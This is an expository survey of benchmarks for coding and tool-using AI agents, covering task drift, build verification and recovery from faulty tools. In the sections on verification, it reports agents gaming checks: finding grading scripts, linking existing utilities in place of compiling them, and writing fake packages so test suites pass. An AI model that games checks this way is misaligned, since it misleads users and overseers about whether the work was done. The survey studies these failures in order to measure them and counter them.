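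The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Of the eight, two were too easy, two were tasks that models refused to do, two had publicly available solutions, and two had unresolved problems. The team counts a task as too easy when every current model it tests solves the task five times out of five.

Since version 4.0, the version number tells users what to do with old results:

| Part of the number that changes | What the team changed | Old results |
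|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | Tasks, instructions, tools or the agent's resources | Run the agents again |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Tests | Grade the saved files again |
| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, unreliable reference solutions or unpinned dependencies | Keep them |

In October 2026, Snorkel AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 first on version 4.0 with 64.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8% and GPT-6 Astra with 58.2%. Its highest listed score on version 3.0 was 42.7%, for Claude Opus 5. The models, tasks and time limits all changed between the two versions, so the difference in scores doesn't measure progress.

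### Open internet or frozen dependencies

Most of the drift comes from internet access. One task in version 1.0 was to download a YouTube video, and YouTube kept changing its defenses against automated programs, so a solution that had worked could later fail. Version 2.0 dropped that task and froze the contents of its container images, but agents could still download packages and read web pages. Twelve of its 89 tasks drifted in the six months before version 2.1. At that rate, about a quarter of the tasks would drift within a year.

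The alternative is to store a copy of everything a task needs and cut the internet connection. The task then stays the same, but it becomes less like real work, in which programmers look up documentation and install current packages. It also limits the agent to solutions that the task's author foresaw, since the agent can't use a library that isn't in the container. As a compromise, version 2.1 removed outside dependencies where possible and pinned the rest, which means requesting one exact version of each.

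Version 3.0 deliberately kept the internet open. The team tells agents not to search for solutions to the tasks and says that this works surprisingly well. But an instruction is weak protection if a model will use any available means to pass. The team still had to drop two tasks with public solutions in version 4.0, and agents on TheAgentCompany found grading scripts without anyone suggesting it.

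The version numbers don't solve the problem of drift either, because they record only the team's own changes. If somebody else updates a package, two runs on version 4.0.0 three months apart can use different versions of it. Pinning the dependency afterward changes only the third part of the number, so the older results stay on the leaderboard even if some of those agents worked with a different package.

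Drift is partly a defect, but it's also useful for studying recovery, because a package that has moved or changed is a realistic state error. Agents often seem to cope with it. In build-pov-ray, where the agent compiles a program for rendering images, drift had broken the reference solution, and the repair changed only that solution. Agents had still passed in 75.0% of attempts on version 2.0. Some may have replaced the broken dependency, which a fixed script can't do, but the pass rate doesn't show how many.

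## Build systems: compiling open-source projects in Build-Bench

*Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) tests only builds, using 148 open-source C and C++ projects, while Terminal-Bench mixes builds with other work.

A build turns source code into programs or libraries that a computer can run. It usually has four steps. First, the agent installs the dependencies, the outside libraries and tools the project needs. A configuration script then checks what the computer has and prepares the build. The compiler translates each source file into machine code, and the linker joins the results with the libraries.

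Build output can run to thousands of lines, and errors tend to appear late. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up DataHub, a project with a web interface. The agent's seventh command installed version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. The installation succeeded, but this version lacks an old hashing method that the web interface needs, and the failure appeared only at command 14. Undoing the last command would have left the wrong version in place.

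Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *SetupX* that a failed installation can also leave package conflicts that a simple undo doesn't fix.

### A random sample instead of famous projects

An earlier test, CompileAgentBench, used 100 well-known projects averaging more than 8,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. But 99.88% of C and C++ projects on GitHub have fewer than 500 stars. Well-known projects tend to have good documentation, and models may have memorized how to build them. An agent called CompileAgent built 89% of the projects in CompileAgentBench but only 50.7% of those in Build-Bench.

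Zhang and colleagues removed copies, apparent coursework and projects with fewer than 50 stars, then drew 385 projects at random. Human experts tried to build each one and kept 148, dropping those that target another operating system, lack essential files or have errors the experts couldn't fix. The scores therefore apply only to projects that people can build, and the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can correctly report that a build is impossible.

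The agent starts with the project's code and README file in a fresh Linux container with few packages. Builds fail because the code is old, a library is missing or the documentation is incomplete, not because anyone injected faults. Twelve projects have no build instructions.

The experts listed the program and library files that each project should produce. A build is a strict success if all the listed file names exist afterward, and a flexible success if at least one does. The table also shows how often each method produced any binary file, the check older tools used. All figures are percentages.

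| Method | Any binary file | Strict success | Flexible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblage (fixed rules) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| GHCC (fixed rules) | 30.2 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| o3-mini, one attempt | 63.5 | 33.1 | 36.5 |
| o3-mini, agent | 67.6 | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| o3-mini, agent with retrieval | 79.9 | 63.1 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | 64.9 | 37.2 | 39.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agent | 83.1 | 64.1 | 70.9 |
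| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agent with retrieval | 85.2 | 67.6 | 73.0 |

In the one-attempt rows, the model writes all the commands in advance and never receives error messages. The agent receives the output and can try again, which raised Claude's strict success rate by 27 points. This gap is Build-Bench's closest equivalent to a recovery score.

Retrieval means searching for build instructions before starting. The model reads the README and, if it decides the information there isn't enough, follows up to three links at a time for at most three rounds. Retrieval helped o3-mini much more than Claude. When Zhang and colleagues gave o3-mini the correct instructions, it reached 68.2%, only five points more than with its own search.

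Retrieval hurt one model, Qwen3 Coder, whose strict success rate fell from 57.4% to 34.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model specialized in code is worse at reading documentation, but Qwen3 Coder found the right source of instructions as often as o3-mini did, so this explanation is doubtful.

### A failed build and its repair

Suppose an agent has to build a small image viewer that needs libpng, a library for PNG images. The project's script for CMake, a common configuration tool, wrongly lists libpng as optional.

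| Agent's step | What happens | Evidence the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Configure | The script doesn't find libpng and continues without PNG support | One line in a long log: "Looking for png.h - not found" |
| Compile and link | The linker stops because a function for saving PNG files is missing | "undefined reference to save_png", with no mention of libpng |
| Install libpng | The installation succeeds | A success message |
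| Configure and build again | The linker stops again, because CMake saved the result of its earlier search and didn't repeat it | The same error, but no new line about png.h |
| Delete the build folder, configure and build | The build succeeds | "Looking for png.h - found", and the viewer opens a PNG |

This build has two state errors. The first is that the container lacks libpng, which the program needs, and the log shows this well before the build stops. The second arises after libpng is installed, because CMake's saved result no longer matches the software in the container. The only sign of this mismatch is that the original error persists. An agent that concludes libpng wasn't the problem may start rewriting correct source code.

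In one Build-Bench project, Git would not download some of the code because another user owned the folder. The build then failed with the error "No rule to make target 'install'", which the agent can't resolve until it fixes the ownership problem. In another project, the agent ran CMake in the wrong folder and gave up without looking in the folder next to it. But one agent got a ten-year-old project to compile by replacing names that a newer image library no longer supported, a change no fixed set of rules would have made.

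*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing compilation errors, separates finding a fault from fixing it. In one setting, the model is given the fault's location and writes a single repair, while in the other, an agent gets only the raw compiler log.

Li and colleagues' agent, HerAgent, uses snapshots to deal with leftovers. It groups commands into stages, such as installing system packages, and saves the container after each stage that passes a check. If a later error seems to come from an earlier stage, the agent restores the snapshot from before that stage. It did this in 20 runs, 14 of which succeeded. On 54 projects, the full system had a success rate of 90.7%, compared with 53.7% for a version that only undid individual commands and 46.3% for one that rewrote the whole script after each failure.

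### CXXCrafter's results on popular projects

The CXXCrafter agent (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most leftovers from earlier attempts by writing all its commands into a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for creating a container. After an error, it edits the file and runs it again.

Yu and colleagues first had four programmers build 100 popular C and C++ projects. The default build commands worked for only 21. The programmers spent about 153 hours on the others and resolved 384 errors, 263 of which were caused by missing libraries. Of the 51 projects that failed at first because of missing dependencies, 28 didn't mention those dependencies in their documentation.

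The programmers eventually built 86 of the 100 projects, and CXXCrafter built 75, including three that the programmers could not build. In one of those three, the agent noticed a version requirement in a file that the programmers had overlooked. This suggests that Build-Bench's experts may also have discarded some projects that an agent could build.

Feedback mattered even more here than in Build-Bench. CXXCrafter built 22 projects when it couldn't correct errors, 69 with up to five rounds of correction, 75 with up to ten and 74 with up to twenty. It made most of its successful fixes in the early rounds.

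With GPT-4o, CXXCrafter built 78.1% of the 752 projects in its study, while Build-Bench's own agent averaged 53.0% strict success on Build-Bench with the same model. Much of this gap probably arises because Build-Bench's projects are harder to build. Default commands alone built 39.0% of the projects in the CXXCrafter study, while GHCC, which also follows fixed rules, reached only 10.1% on Build-Bench. The grading also differed. Yu and colleagues inspected the commands and logs by hand in the CXXCrafter study, whereas Build-Bench checks file names.

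### Build and setup benchmarks in 2026

Newer work mostly tests environment setup, in which the agent prepares a project so that its code or tests can run. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published results for HerAgent on four setup benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 and three attempts per project. The rates for an average attempt and for all three attempts are calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark | Projects | What counts as success | At least one of three | Average attempt | All three |
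|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench | 50 | Tests run with the expected numbers of passes, failures and skips | 80.0% | 67.3% | 46.0% |
| SetupBench, project setup | 54 | A prepared command reports success | 90.7% | 72.8% | 46.3% |
| Installamatic-Bench | 40 | At least one test passes | 92.5% | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| Repo2Run-Bench | 420 | The test program can find or run the tests | 94.0% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

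The headline scores all count a project as a success if HerAgent sets it up at least once in three attempts, which makes the agent look much more reliable than it is. HerAgent succeeded on all three attempts for fewer than half of the SetupBench projects. The benchmark with the strictest check also has the lowest score, though its projects may also be harder.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *EnvPilot* that their agent succeeded on 75.0% of AES-Bench, their set of 112 projects in nine programming languages, with a single attempt at each. The agent searches a store of 667 problems and solutions from earlier setup attempts. SetupX, which also reuses past repairs, passed on 92% of 100 Python projects, 19 percentage points more than Claude Code with the same model. Zhou and colleagues graded every agent with SetupX's own verification method, in which one language model looks for faults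 and another checks them.

### What proves that a build worked

The easiest check is the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. However, a build script can hide errors. Yu and colleagues found that choosing the wrong build target in the LocalAI project produced no error. An agent can also leave out the build command, which produces no error because nothing is built.

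Checking for output files catches a build that produced nothing, but the files may come from a failed attempt or from a bundled library that compiled before the main program failed. This explains why GHCC left a binary file in 30.2% of projects but produced all the expected files in only 10.1%. Even files with the right names may not have been built by the agent. *CompileBench* (Grabowski, 2025) asked GPT-5-mini to compile a 2003 version of some basic Linux utilities, but the model instead created links with the right names to the utilities already on the system.

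CompileBench caught this because it also tests what the programs do. For curl, which sends web requests, it checks the version number and makes the program send a request. These checks also detect a program of the wrong kind. Models had a 96% success rate on a normal build of curl, but only 2% when Grabowski asked for a version for ARM64 processors with all its libraries included.

A project's test suite gives stronger evidence, but only if the tests run. Repo2Run's usual check only loads the test files and lists the tests. Static checks, which don't run any code, are weaker still. According to Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Zhou and colleagues found that 90% of projects passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the container imported the packages.

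Tests can also fail after a correct build. Of 24 CXXCrafter builds that produced test programs, two failed their tests because the server had no sound connection or display. *RepoLaunch* (2026) therefore requires only that most tests pass, including those for the main functions. Human reviewers checked 100 accepted builds and found that two were incomplete.

Matter shows how an agent can make a whole test suite pass without a working setup. Its test projects needed a package that the agent couldn't legitimately obtain, such as one on a company's private server. Agents should have reported this, but they usually wrote a fake package with the same name, and the tests passed. SetupX and Repo2Run mostly reported these runs as successes, so scores that depend on their own checks call for caution.

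Telling agents not to fake the package helped only partly. In SetupX, they faked it in all 16 runs without such a rule and in 15 of 24 with it. In a simpler harness, Matter combined an explicit ban with a tool for reporting the problem, and ended the run once the agent used the tool. Neither of the two models then faked the package in any of its 16 runs, and both still set up a control project where setup was possible. In Repo2Run, the same approach worked only after Matter replaced a prompt that heavily emphasized passing the tests.

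Repeating the build in a clean container also catches builds that work only because of a repair the agent didn't record. When HerAgent fixed errors in the running container but didn't add the fixes to its script, its final success rate dropped from 90.7% to 25.9%. The most convincing verifier would repeat the build from scratch, check for the expected files and use the program for its intended purpose.

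### Real compilers, stored packages

Benchmark builders rarely mock build tools. A compiler's error messages depend on the source code, libraries and options, so an accurate mock would have to be almost a compiler itself. Running the real compiler in a container is much easier. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) goes further and uses a live build service. Agents repair packages that have to run on a different type of processor, upload them to the service and receive its logs.

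Benchmarks can usefully replace the package server. CXXCrafter downloads packages from the internet, and Yu and colleagues warn that a missing source can change its results. CXXCrafter built 96 of 100 recent versions of a group of projects but only 81 of 100 versions from across their history, partly because old packages were hard to find.

A package mirror is a stored copy of such a server. If it doesn't change, the same installation command always gets the same version. A pinned image also keeps the rest of the installed software the same. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) checks each setup in a fixed, minimal image so that software already on the tester's computer can't help. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a test of programming rather than setup, stores finished environments and runs the tests five times to remove unstable ones.

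An environment with the dependencies already installed wouldn't suit Build-Bench, because installing them is part of the task. A mirror would leave that work to the agent and prevent most task drift, but it would make the benchmark less realistic, just as in Terminal-Bench.

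## Data parsing and changed interfaces: ToolBench-X

An agent that misreads a tool's reply rarely gets an error message, whereas a failed build usually produces one. Many tools reply in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values and lets a value contain further pairs. Reading these replies is a separate skill from calling the tool, because an agent can choose the right tool, send correct arguments and still pick the wrong number from the reply.

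*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a journey from Munich to Stockholm via Helsinki. A model had to find the arrival airport of flight 1406, which covers only the first leg, to Helsinki. It answered Stockholm because the tool's reply also lists an arrival airport for the whole journey. In another reply, a hotel room has three similar fields called name, room_name and name_without_policy, each with a different value. One service stores prices as text beginning with "USD", so a program that expects plain numbers fails.

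### How accurately models read long replies

Kate and colleagues wrote 1,298 questions about real replies from six services, including hotel bookings, seat maps and company filings. The replies averaged 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the service. Extraction questions require one value, filtering questions require every entry that meets a condition, and aggregation questions require a result that combines several entries, such as a count. Fifteen models either answered directly or wrote a Python program to find the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

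| Model | Method | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct answer | 94.8 | 41.9 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
| | Program | 65.3 | 50.0 | 72.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 91.4 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| | Program | 72.6 | 63.7 | 74.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Direct answer | 30.9 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 28.4 |
| | Program | 78.3 | 60.4 | 88.6 | 75.4 |

Models did better at filtering and aggregation when they used programs, but most extracted single values more accurately by reading the reply themselves. Adding a description of the reply's structure raised GPT-oss-120b's score with programs to 83.2%, the highest of these results.

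GPT-oss-120b scored zero on filtering, probably more because of how it formatted its answers than because it misread the data. The grader ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and list order, but it rejected answers with extra text. Another reasoning model's answers averaged 1,044 characters, while the correct answers had about six.

As tool replies grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. Models also found answers more easily when they were near the end of a reply. When Kate and colleagues kept only the fields needed for the answer, replies shrank to about a twelfth of their length and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

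Missing values are harder to test fairly. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on single tool calls and removed evidence from some of the replies. The models recovered the original answer in only 14.2% of these cases. But a human annotator judged that only 7 of 20 heavily damaged replies allowed even partial recovery, compared with all 20 lightly damaged ones. For most of the heavily damaged replies, an agent could at best report that the value was missing, which the benchmark does not credit.

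Changing the notation can also affect performance, even when no information is lost. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) converted tool descriptions and results from JSON to TOON, a more compact notation. Mistral Small's score on one part of BFCL fell from 89% to 53%, but it gained 13 points on a different benchmark. On average, Qwen3-32B with reasoning did about as well with TOON as with JSON. The effect of a new format therefore depends heavily on the model and the test.

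### Five hazards in ToolBench-X

An agent that reads perfectly can still go wrong if a tool no longer behaves as described. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolBench-X to test this. The benchmark has 1,106 tasks, such as tracking orders, planning budgets and adding up calories. Three quarters of them use four tools.

A language model wrote each task with one fixed answer and executable Python tools for reaching it. A model then altered the working tools to introduce one of five kinds of fault, called hazards. Software checked that the original tools produced the answer and that there was still at least one way to reach it with the altered tools. Five reviewers also spent a total of 800 hours checking the tasks.

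The table gives an example of each hazard. The calorie and coupon tasks come from the benchmark, but the details of their faults and the other three examples are made up for illustration.

| Hazard | Example | Recovery path |
|---|---|---|
| Changed specification | A parcel tool's description promises kilograms, but it now returns grams in a renamed field | Match the new field to the description and convert the unit |
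| Garbled call | The agent requests a price in euros, but the software between agent and tool drops the currency, so the tool uses dollars | Notice the wrong currency and rebuild the call |
| Failed execution | One of several calorie lookups times out | Retry or use another tool, and add up the total (619 kcal) only when every value is there |
| Changed output format | A tool returns the text "$48.50" inside an extra layer of JSON instead of the number 48.5 | Extract the value and write it in the required form |
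| Conflicting sources | The agent needs a coupon that several shops accept, but one shop's list is incomplete and lacks the shared code | Check each list, complete the short one, then find the shared code (SAVE10) |

When sources conflict, the correct answer is always the one that the undamaged tools produce, whether or not most sources agree with it. The next section, on ToolMaze, covers faults that silently replace a correct value with a plausible wrong one.

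### Results by hazard

Twelve models took the full test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each of five models solved and the average for all twelve. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Changed specification (141 tasks) | Garbled call (173) | Failed execution (265) | Changed output format (264) | Conflicting sources (263) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
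| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 46.8 | 35.3 | 45.7 | 75.0 | 46.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 28.3 | 35.8 | 72.7 | 35.0 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8 | 27.2 | 35.5 | 66.3 | 33.5 | 42.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 65.5 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.8 | 12.7 | 17.7 | 33.0 | 13.7 | 21.2 |
| Average of twelve | 42.3 | 26.0 | 32.6 | 58.1 | 31.9 | 38.8 |

Only Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite passed 50% overall, and it stayed below 60%. All twelve models did best with changed output formats and worst with garbled calls. A plausible reason is that a reply in an odd format still contains the right value, while a garbled call can return a normal-looking answer to a request the agent didn't make.

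However, each task has only one hazard, which Tian and colleagues chose to suit the task. GPT-5.4's scores of 72.7% and 28.3% therefore come from different tasks, and the tasks with garbled calls may be harder. Scores on the undamaged tools would help show whether they are, but Tian and colleagues report them for only five models, on a sample of 200 tasks. At least two of the five, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are not among the twelve models in the main results, so at least nine of the twelve have no reported score on undamaged tools.

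On that sample, the hazards lowered scores by roughly 35 to 50 points. This is good evidence that the hazards cause many of the failures, but the drop isn't broken down by hazard. Other researchers could get that breakdown by running the tools with the faults switched off, although Tian and colleagues license the benchmark for academic research only.

ToolRobustBench makes a cleaner comparison because it reports undamaged scores for all seven of its models and applies different kinds of damage to the same basic tasks:

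| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| No damage | 97.9% |
| Changed tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| Unclear or distracting requests | 77.3% |
| Runtime failures | 68.8% |
| Altered tool outputs | 45.5% |

Changed output formats are the easiest category in ToolBench-X, while altered outputs are the hardest in ToolRobustBench. The categories differ, since ToolRobustBench also removes values, corrupts them and adds competing ones. But models scored just 46.0% on ToolRobustBench even when only the structure of the reply was noisy. ToolBench-X's high scores for changed formats are therefore weak evidence that agents cope with altered output in general.

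When ToolRobustBench changes an interface, the agent sees the new names and descriptions before it makes a call. ToolBench-X leaves the description out of date, so the agent has to discover the change from the tool's behavior. An agent may therefore handle a renamed tool easily and still fail when the documentation is wrong.

### Hints and extra attempts

Tian and colleagues used the 200-task sample to test why agents fail. In one condition, an agent that had failed a task tried again with a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools. These hints raised scores by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering roughly 60% to 80% of the loss. In another condition, the agent got ten more steps and a record of its failed attempt, but no explanation. This added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra steps.

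Tian and colleagues conclude that agents' main bottleneck is diagnosing a problem, and that they can often fix it once they know what it is. Other results fit this view. After the first failed call, agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, but models that retried often did not consistently perform better. In nearly half of all failed runs, the agent kept calling tools without making progress.

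The prompts make the conclusion less certain. They tell agents without hints to retry each failed tool no more than once, so an agent that follows its instructions can't recover from a fault that takes two retries. They also allow hints to specify required inputs or a format conversion, and such details give away part of the repair as well as the diagnosis. Both conditions also start only after the benchmark has marked an answer wrong, a signal that an agent working for a real user rarely gets.

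### Whether exact matching penalizes formatting

ToolBench-X describes its grading in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, an answer passes if the final response contains the correct value, or if the state recorded at the end of the task matches it. According to the appendix, the answer must match exactly after surrounding spaces are removed. If the correct answer is 619, "619 kcal" passes under the main text's rule but fails under the appendix's.

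Human reviewers graded 100 tasks themselves and agreed with exact matching on 97. Tian and colleagues then examined the other three and revised answer formats where necessary, so formatting probably has little effect on the overall scores. Any penalty from strict grading is likely to be largest for changed output formats, where converting the value to the required form is part of the task. That would make the true scores for this hazard even higher, so strict grading can't explain why agents do so much worse with garbled calls.

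### Comparison with real faults in MCP software

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied bug reports from 279 projects that provide MCP servers. Of 3,282 reports, 407 concerned MCP itself, and the study assigned 419 fault labels to them. The table matches these labels with the five hazards, but only approximately, because the taxonomy sorts faults by where they arise rather than by what an agent sees.

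| ToolBench-X hazard | Closest real faults | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Changed specification | Mismatched tool interfaces (7), documentation problems (29) | 36 |
| Garbled call | Arguments that don't fit the declared types (14), badly configured requests to outside services (17) | 31 |
| Failed execution | Timeouts, hangs and overload (8), faulty connections to outside resources (6) | 14 |
| Changed output format | Mismatched field names or data types in replies (7) | 7 |
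| Conflicting sources | None | 0 |

Even this generous matching covers only 88 of the 419 labels, or 21%. The largest uncovered group, with 70 labels, is problems with the server's environment, such as missing packages and incompatible operating systems. Another 45 labels concern the connection between the server and the application that runs the agent. These faults often stop the server from starting or connecting, so the agent may have no tools and can only report the problem. ToolBench-X can't test this reporting because every task in it has a reachable answer.

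Other missing faults can appear in the middle of a task:

- **Permissions and logins (19 labels).** A search of a knowledge base failed because its default setting for re-sorting the results needed an extra permission. An agent might recover by turning that setting off.
- **Tools that don't appear properly (19 labels).** One server's tools existed in its code but were missing from the list that the agent's application received.
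- **Oversized replies (7 labels).** One server attached 1,536 numbers to every stored fact, which inflated its replies from about 5,000 tokens to more than 250,000. Harnesses often cut such replies short, a fault that RetryRealistic tests.
- **Mixed-up sessions (3 labels).** Several Claude Code sessions shared a server, and some began to look at the wrong project.

The label counts poorly reflect how often agents encounter each fault. Problems with tool replies make up only 18 of the 419 labels, but they were the most common fault in a survey of 41 people who work with MCP, two thirds of whom had seen them. Temporary outages are probably underrepresented too, since Taraghi and colleagues looked for faults in the servers' own code, and few users file a bug report against an MCP server when an outside service is briefly down.

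## Planned failures with known ways around them: ToolMaze

ToolBench-X gives each task only one kind of fault. ToolMaze, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues presented in *When Tools Fail* (2026), runs the same 400 tasks without faults and then under each of four kinds of fault, which makes the kinds easier to compare. It also includes a list of every valid route through each task, so grading can account for what an agent could still have done after a tool failed.

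### Tasks built as graphs

ToolMaze has 270 hand-written tools that imitate real APIs. Of these, 78 fetch information, 69 transform it and 123 carry out actions such as booking a flight. The replies come from fixed tables, so they are the same in every run. A few tools also keep state. For example, a calendar tool stops offering a time slot once the agent has booked it.

Each task starts as a graph whose points are tool calls and whose arrows show which call needs another's output. A language model assembles the graph, and software then confirms that it has no loops and lists every valid route through it. A model then writes the user's request. Another model sees only the request and infers which tools it requires, and Zhu and colleagues keep the task only if the answer matches the graph.

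The tasks have four levels of complexity, with 100 tasks each:

| Level | Ways around a failed tool | Average length in calls | Average number of valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, since the task is a single chain | 5.3 | 1 |
| 2 | Another tool, or a few smaller steps, can replace one tool | 5.8 | 2 |
| 3 | One chain of tools can replace another chain | 6.7 | 2 |
| 4 | Several parts of the task have replacements | 11.0 | 6 |

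### Four faults in one small graph

Consider a made-up task, shorter than the real ones, in which a user wants to text a friend tomorrow's temperature in Oslo in Fahrenheit. Weather tools A and B both give the temperature in Celsius. In the task's graph, arrows lead from both tools to a converter, and from the converter to a messaging tool. The graph therefore has two valid routes, one through A and one through B. The agent calls A, which has a fault.

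| Fault | What A returns | Shortest recovery | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, temporary | "Service Temporarily Unavailable", on the first call only | Call A again, or call B | Give up after one error |
| Explicit, permanent | "Tool Permanently Removed", on every call | Call B | Keep calling A |
| Silent, temporary | −50 °C, on the first call only | Notice the error, then call A again or call B | Convert −50 °C and send it |
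| Silent, permanent | −50 °C, on every call | Notice the error, then call B | Notice the error but send the number anyway |

Agents made all four kinds of mistake in ToolMaze's published case studies. On level 1, where B doesn't exist, the right response to a permanent fault is to stop and tell the user.

The silent faults are fairly obvious. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write them and told it to make them detectable by common sense or basic logic. The nine types include impossible values, data about the wrong city, and a count of ten items next to an empty list. A forecast of 14 °C instead of 17 °C wouldn't qualify, so agents probably miss a larger share of silent faults in real use.

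ToolMaze also simplifies temporary faults. They disappear after one call, so an immediate retry works even after the error "Too Many Requests", whereas a real service might make the agent wait. The faulty call also never reaches the tool, so a retry can't repeat an action that already took effect, which is a risk UndoBench tests.

### Why the routes and the faulty step are fixed

The grader can use the list of routes to determine whether the agent could still finish the task after the fault. If a route remained, the agent should have taken it; otherwise it should have stopped. The list also gives the smallest number of calls needed to recover, so the grader can distinguish an agent that went straight to B from one that called A ten times first.

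Zhu and colleagues assign the fault to a chosen step rather than a random call. In the Oslo task, that step is getting the forecast, and whichever weather tool the agent calls first becomes the faulty one. If the fault always affected A, an agent that happened to start with B would pass without recovering from a fault. Once A has failed, B is certain to work, so the agent can still finish the task. Every model gets the same prewritten bad reply.

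### Random faults and automatic retries

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, injected faults at random instead. They tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling. A wrapper around the tools triggered a fault in 20% of calls. Nine out of ten faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies.

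But according to the published pseudocode, few of these faults reach the agent. The wrapper itself tries the call up to three more times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls in which the agent sees a fault is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a run of ten calls, the chance of at least one visible fault is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%. Without the automatic retries it would be 89%.

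The score for fault robustness is the accuracy with faults divided by the accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully. If the experiments used the wrapper as published, a simpler explanation for the high scores is that most short runs contained no visible fault.

Injecting faults at random measures how much accuracy a whole system, including its automatic retries, loses when its tools are unreliable. This may be useful to an operator if the fault rates are realistic. ToolMaze measures how the agent itself responds when a tool fails, so the fault has to reach the agent.

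### Success rate, recovery rate and recovery cost

ToolMaze reports three scores. Two of them are simple fractions:

task success rate = successful runs / all runs

recovery rate = runs that recovered / runs that met the fault

An agent recovers if it gets past a temporary fault by retrying, takes another route, or stops when it should. It can recover and still fail the task later.

Recovery cost measures wasted calls. Let c be the number of calls the agent made after the first faulty reply, and c* the smallest number that would have been enough. For a run that met the fault,

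cost = 1 − c* / max(c, c*) if the task succeeded, and 1 if it failed.

A run that never met the fault costs 0. The recovery cost is the average over all runs, so lower is better.

Suppose an agent attempts the Oslo task ten times with a temporary silent fault. In two runs it stops before asking for the weather. In the other eight it gets the faulty reading of −50 °C. It goes on to obtain the right temperature in four of those eight, but in one of the four it texts the wrong person, so three runs succeed. After the bad reply, the agent needs only three calls to finish (weather, converter, message). Two of the successful runs use three calls and the other uses six, for a penalty of 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

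task success rate = 3/10 = 30%

recovery rate = 4/8 = 50%

recovery cost = (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 0.55

The measure is flawed because it gives the two runs that stopped early a cost of zero. Averaged over only the eight runs that met the fault, the cost would be 0.69.

This flaw affects the published scores. On level 1 with permanent silent faults, the percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the fault in 95 of 100 runs and recovered in 12, while Qwen3.5-397B met it in 80 and recovered in 6. Yet Qwen has the better recovery cost, at 79% against Claude's 92%. If only runs that met the fault were counted, Qwen's cost would be 99% and Claude's 97%. The recovery rate is therefore the safer score for comparing models.

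### How much harder silent faults are

The table shows success rates in percent for five of the nine models. In each pair, the left number comes from the standard prompt and the right one from a prompt warning the agent that tools may fail.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 27.00 → 39.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
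| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60.00 → 66.25 | 32.50 → 37.00 | 8.00 → 14.75 | 8.50 → 17.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.00 → 42.50 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12.00 → 25.50 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.50 | 36.50 → 44.25 | 22.75 → 25.25 | 9.50 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.00 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the recovery rate falls by about 37% when faults are silent. This figure is the average of two gaps in percentage points, measured across all nine models with the warning prompt. For temporary faults, the recovery rate was 81.4% when they were explicit and 27.7% when they were silent. For permanent faults, it was 38.1% and 17.6%. The relative drop is larger, at 62%, because the average recovery rate fell from 59.8% to 22.6%.

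Success also depends on the kind of detour. With permanent explicit faults and the standard prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 68% of level 2 tasks but only 38% of level 3 tasks. Both levels average two routes per task, so the number of routes can't explain the gap. Replacing a whole chain of tools is probably harder than replacing one tool.

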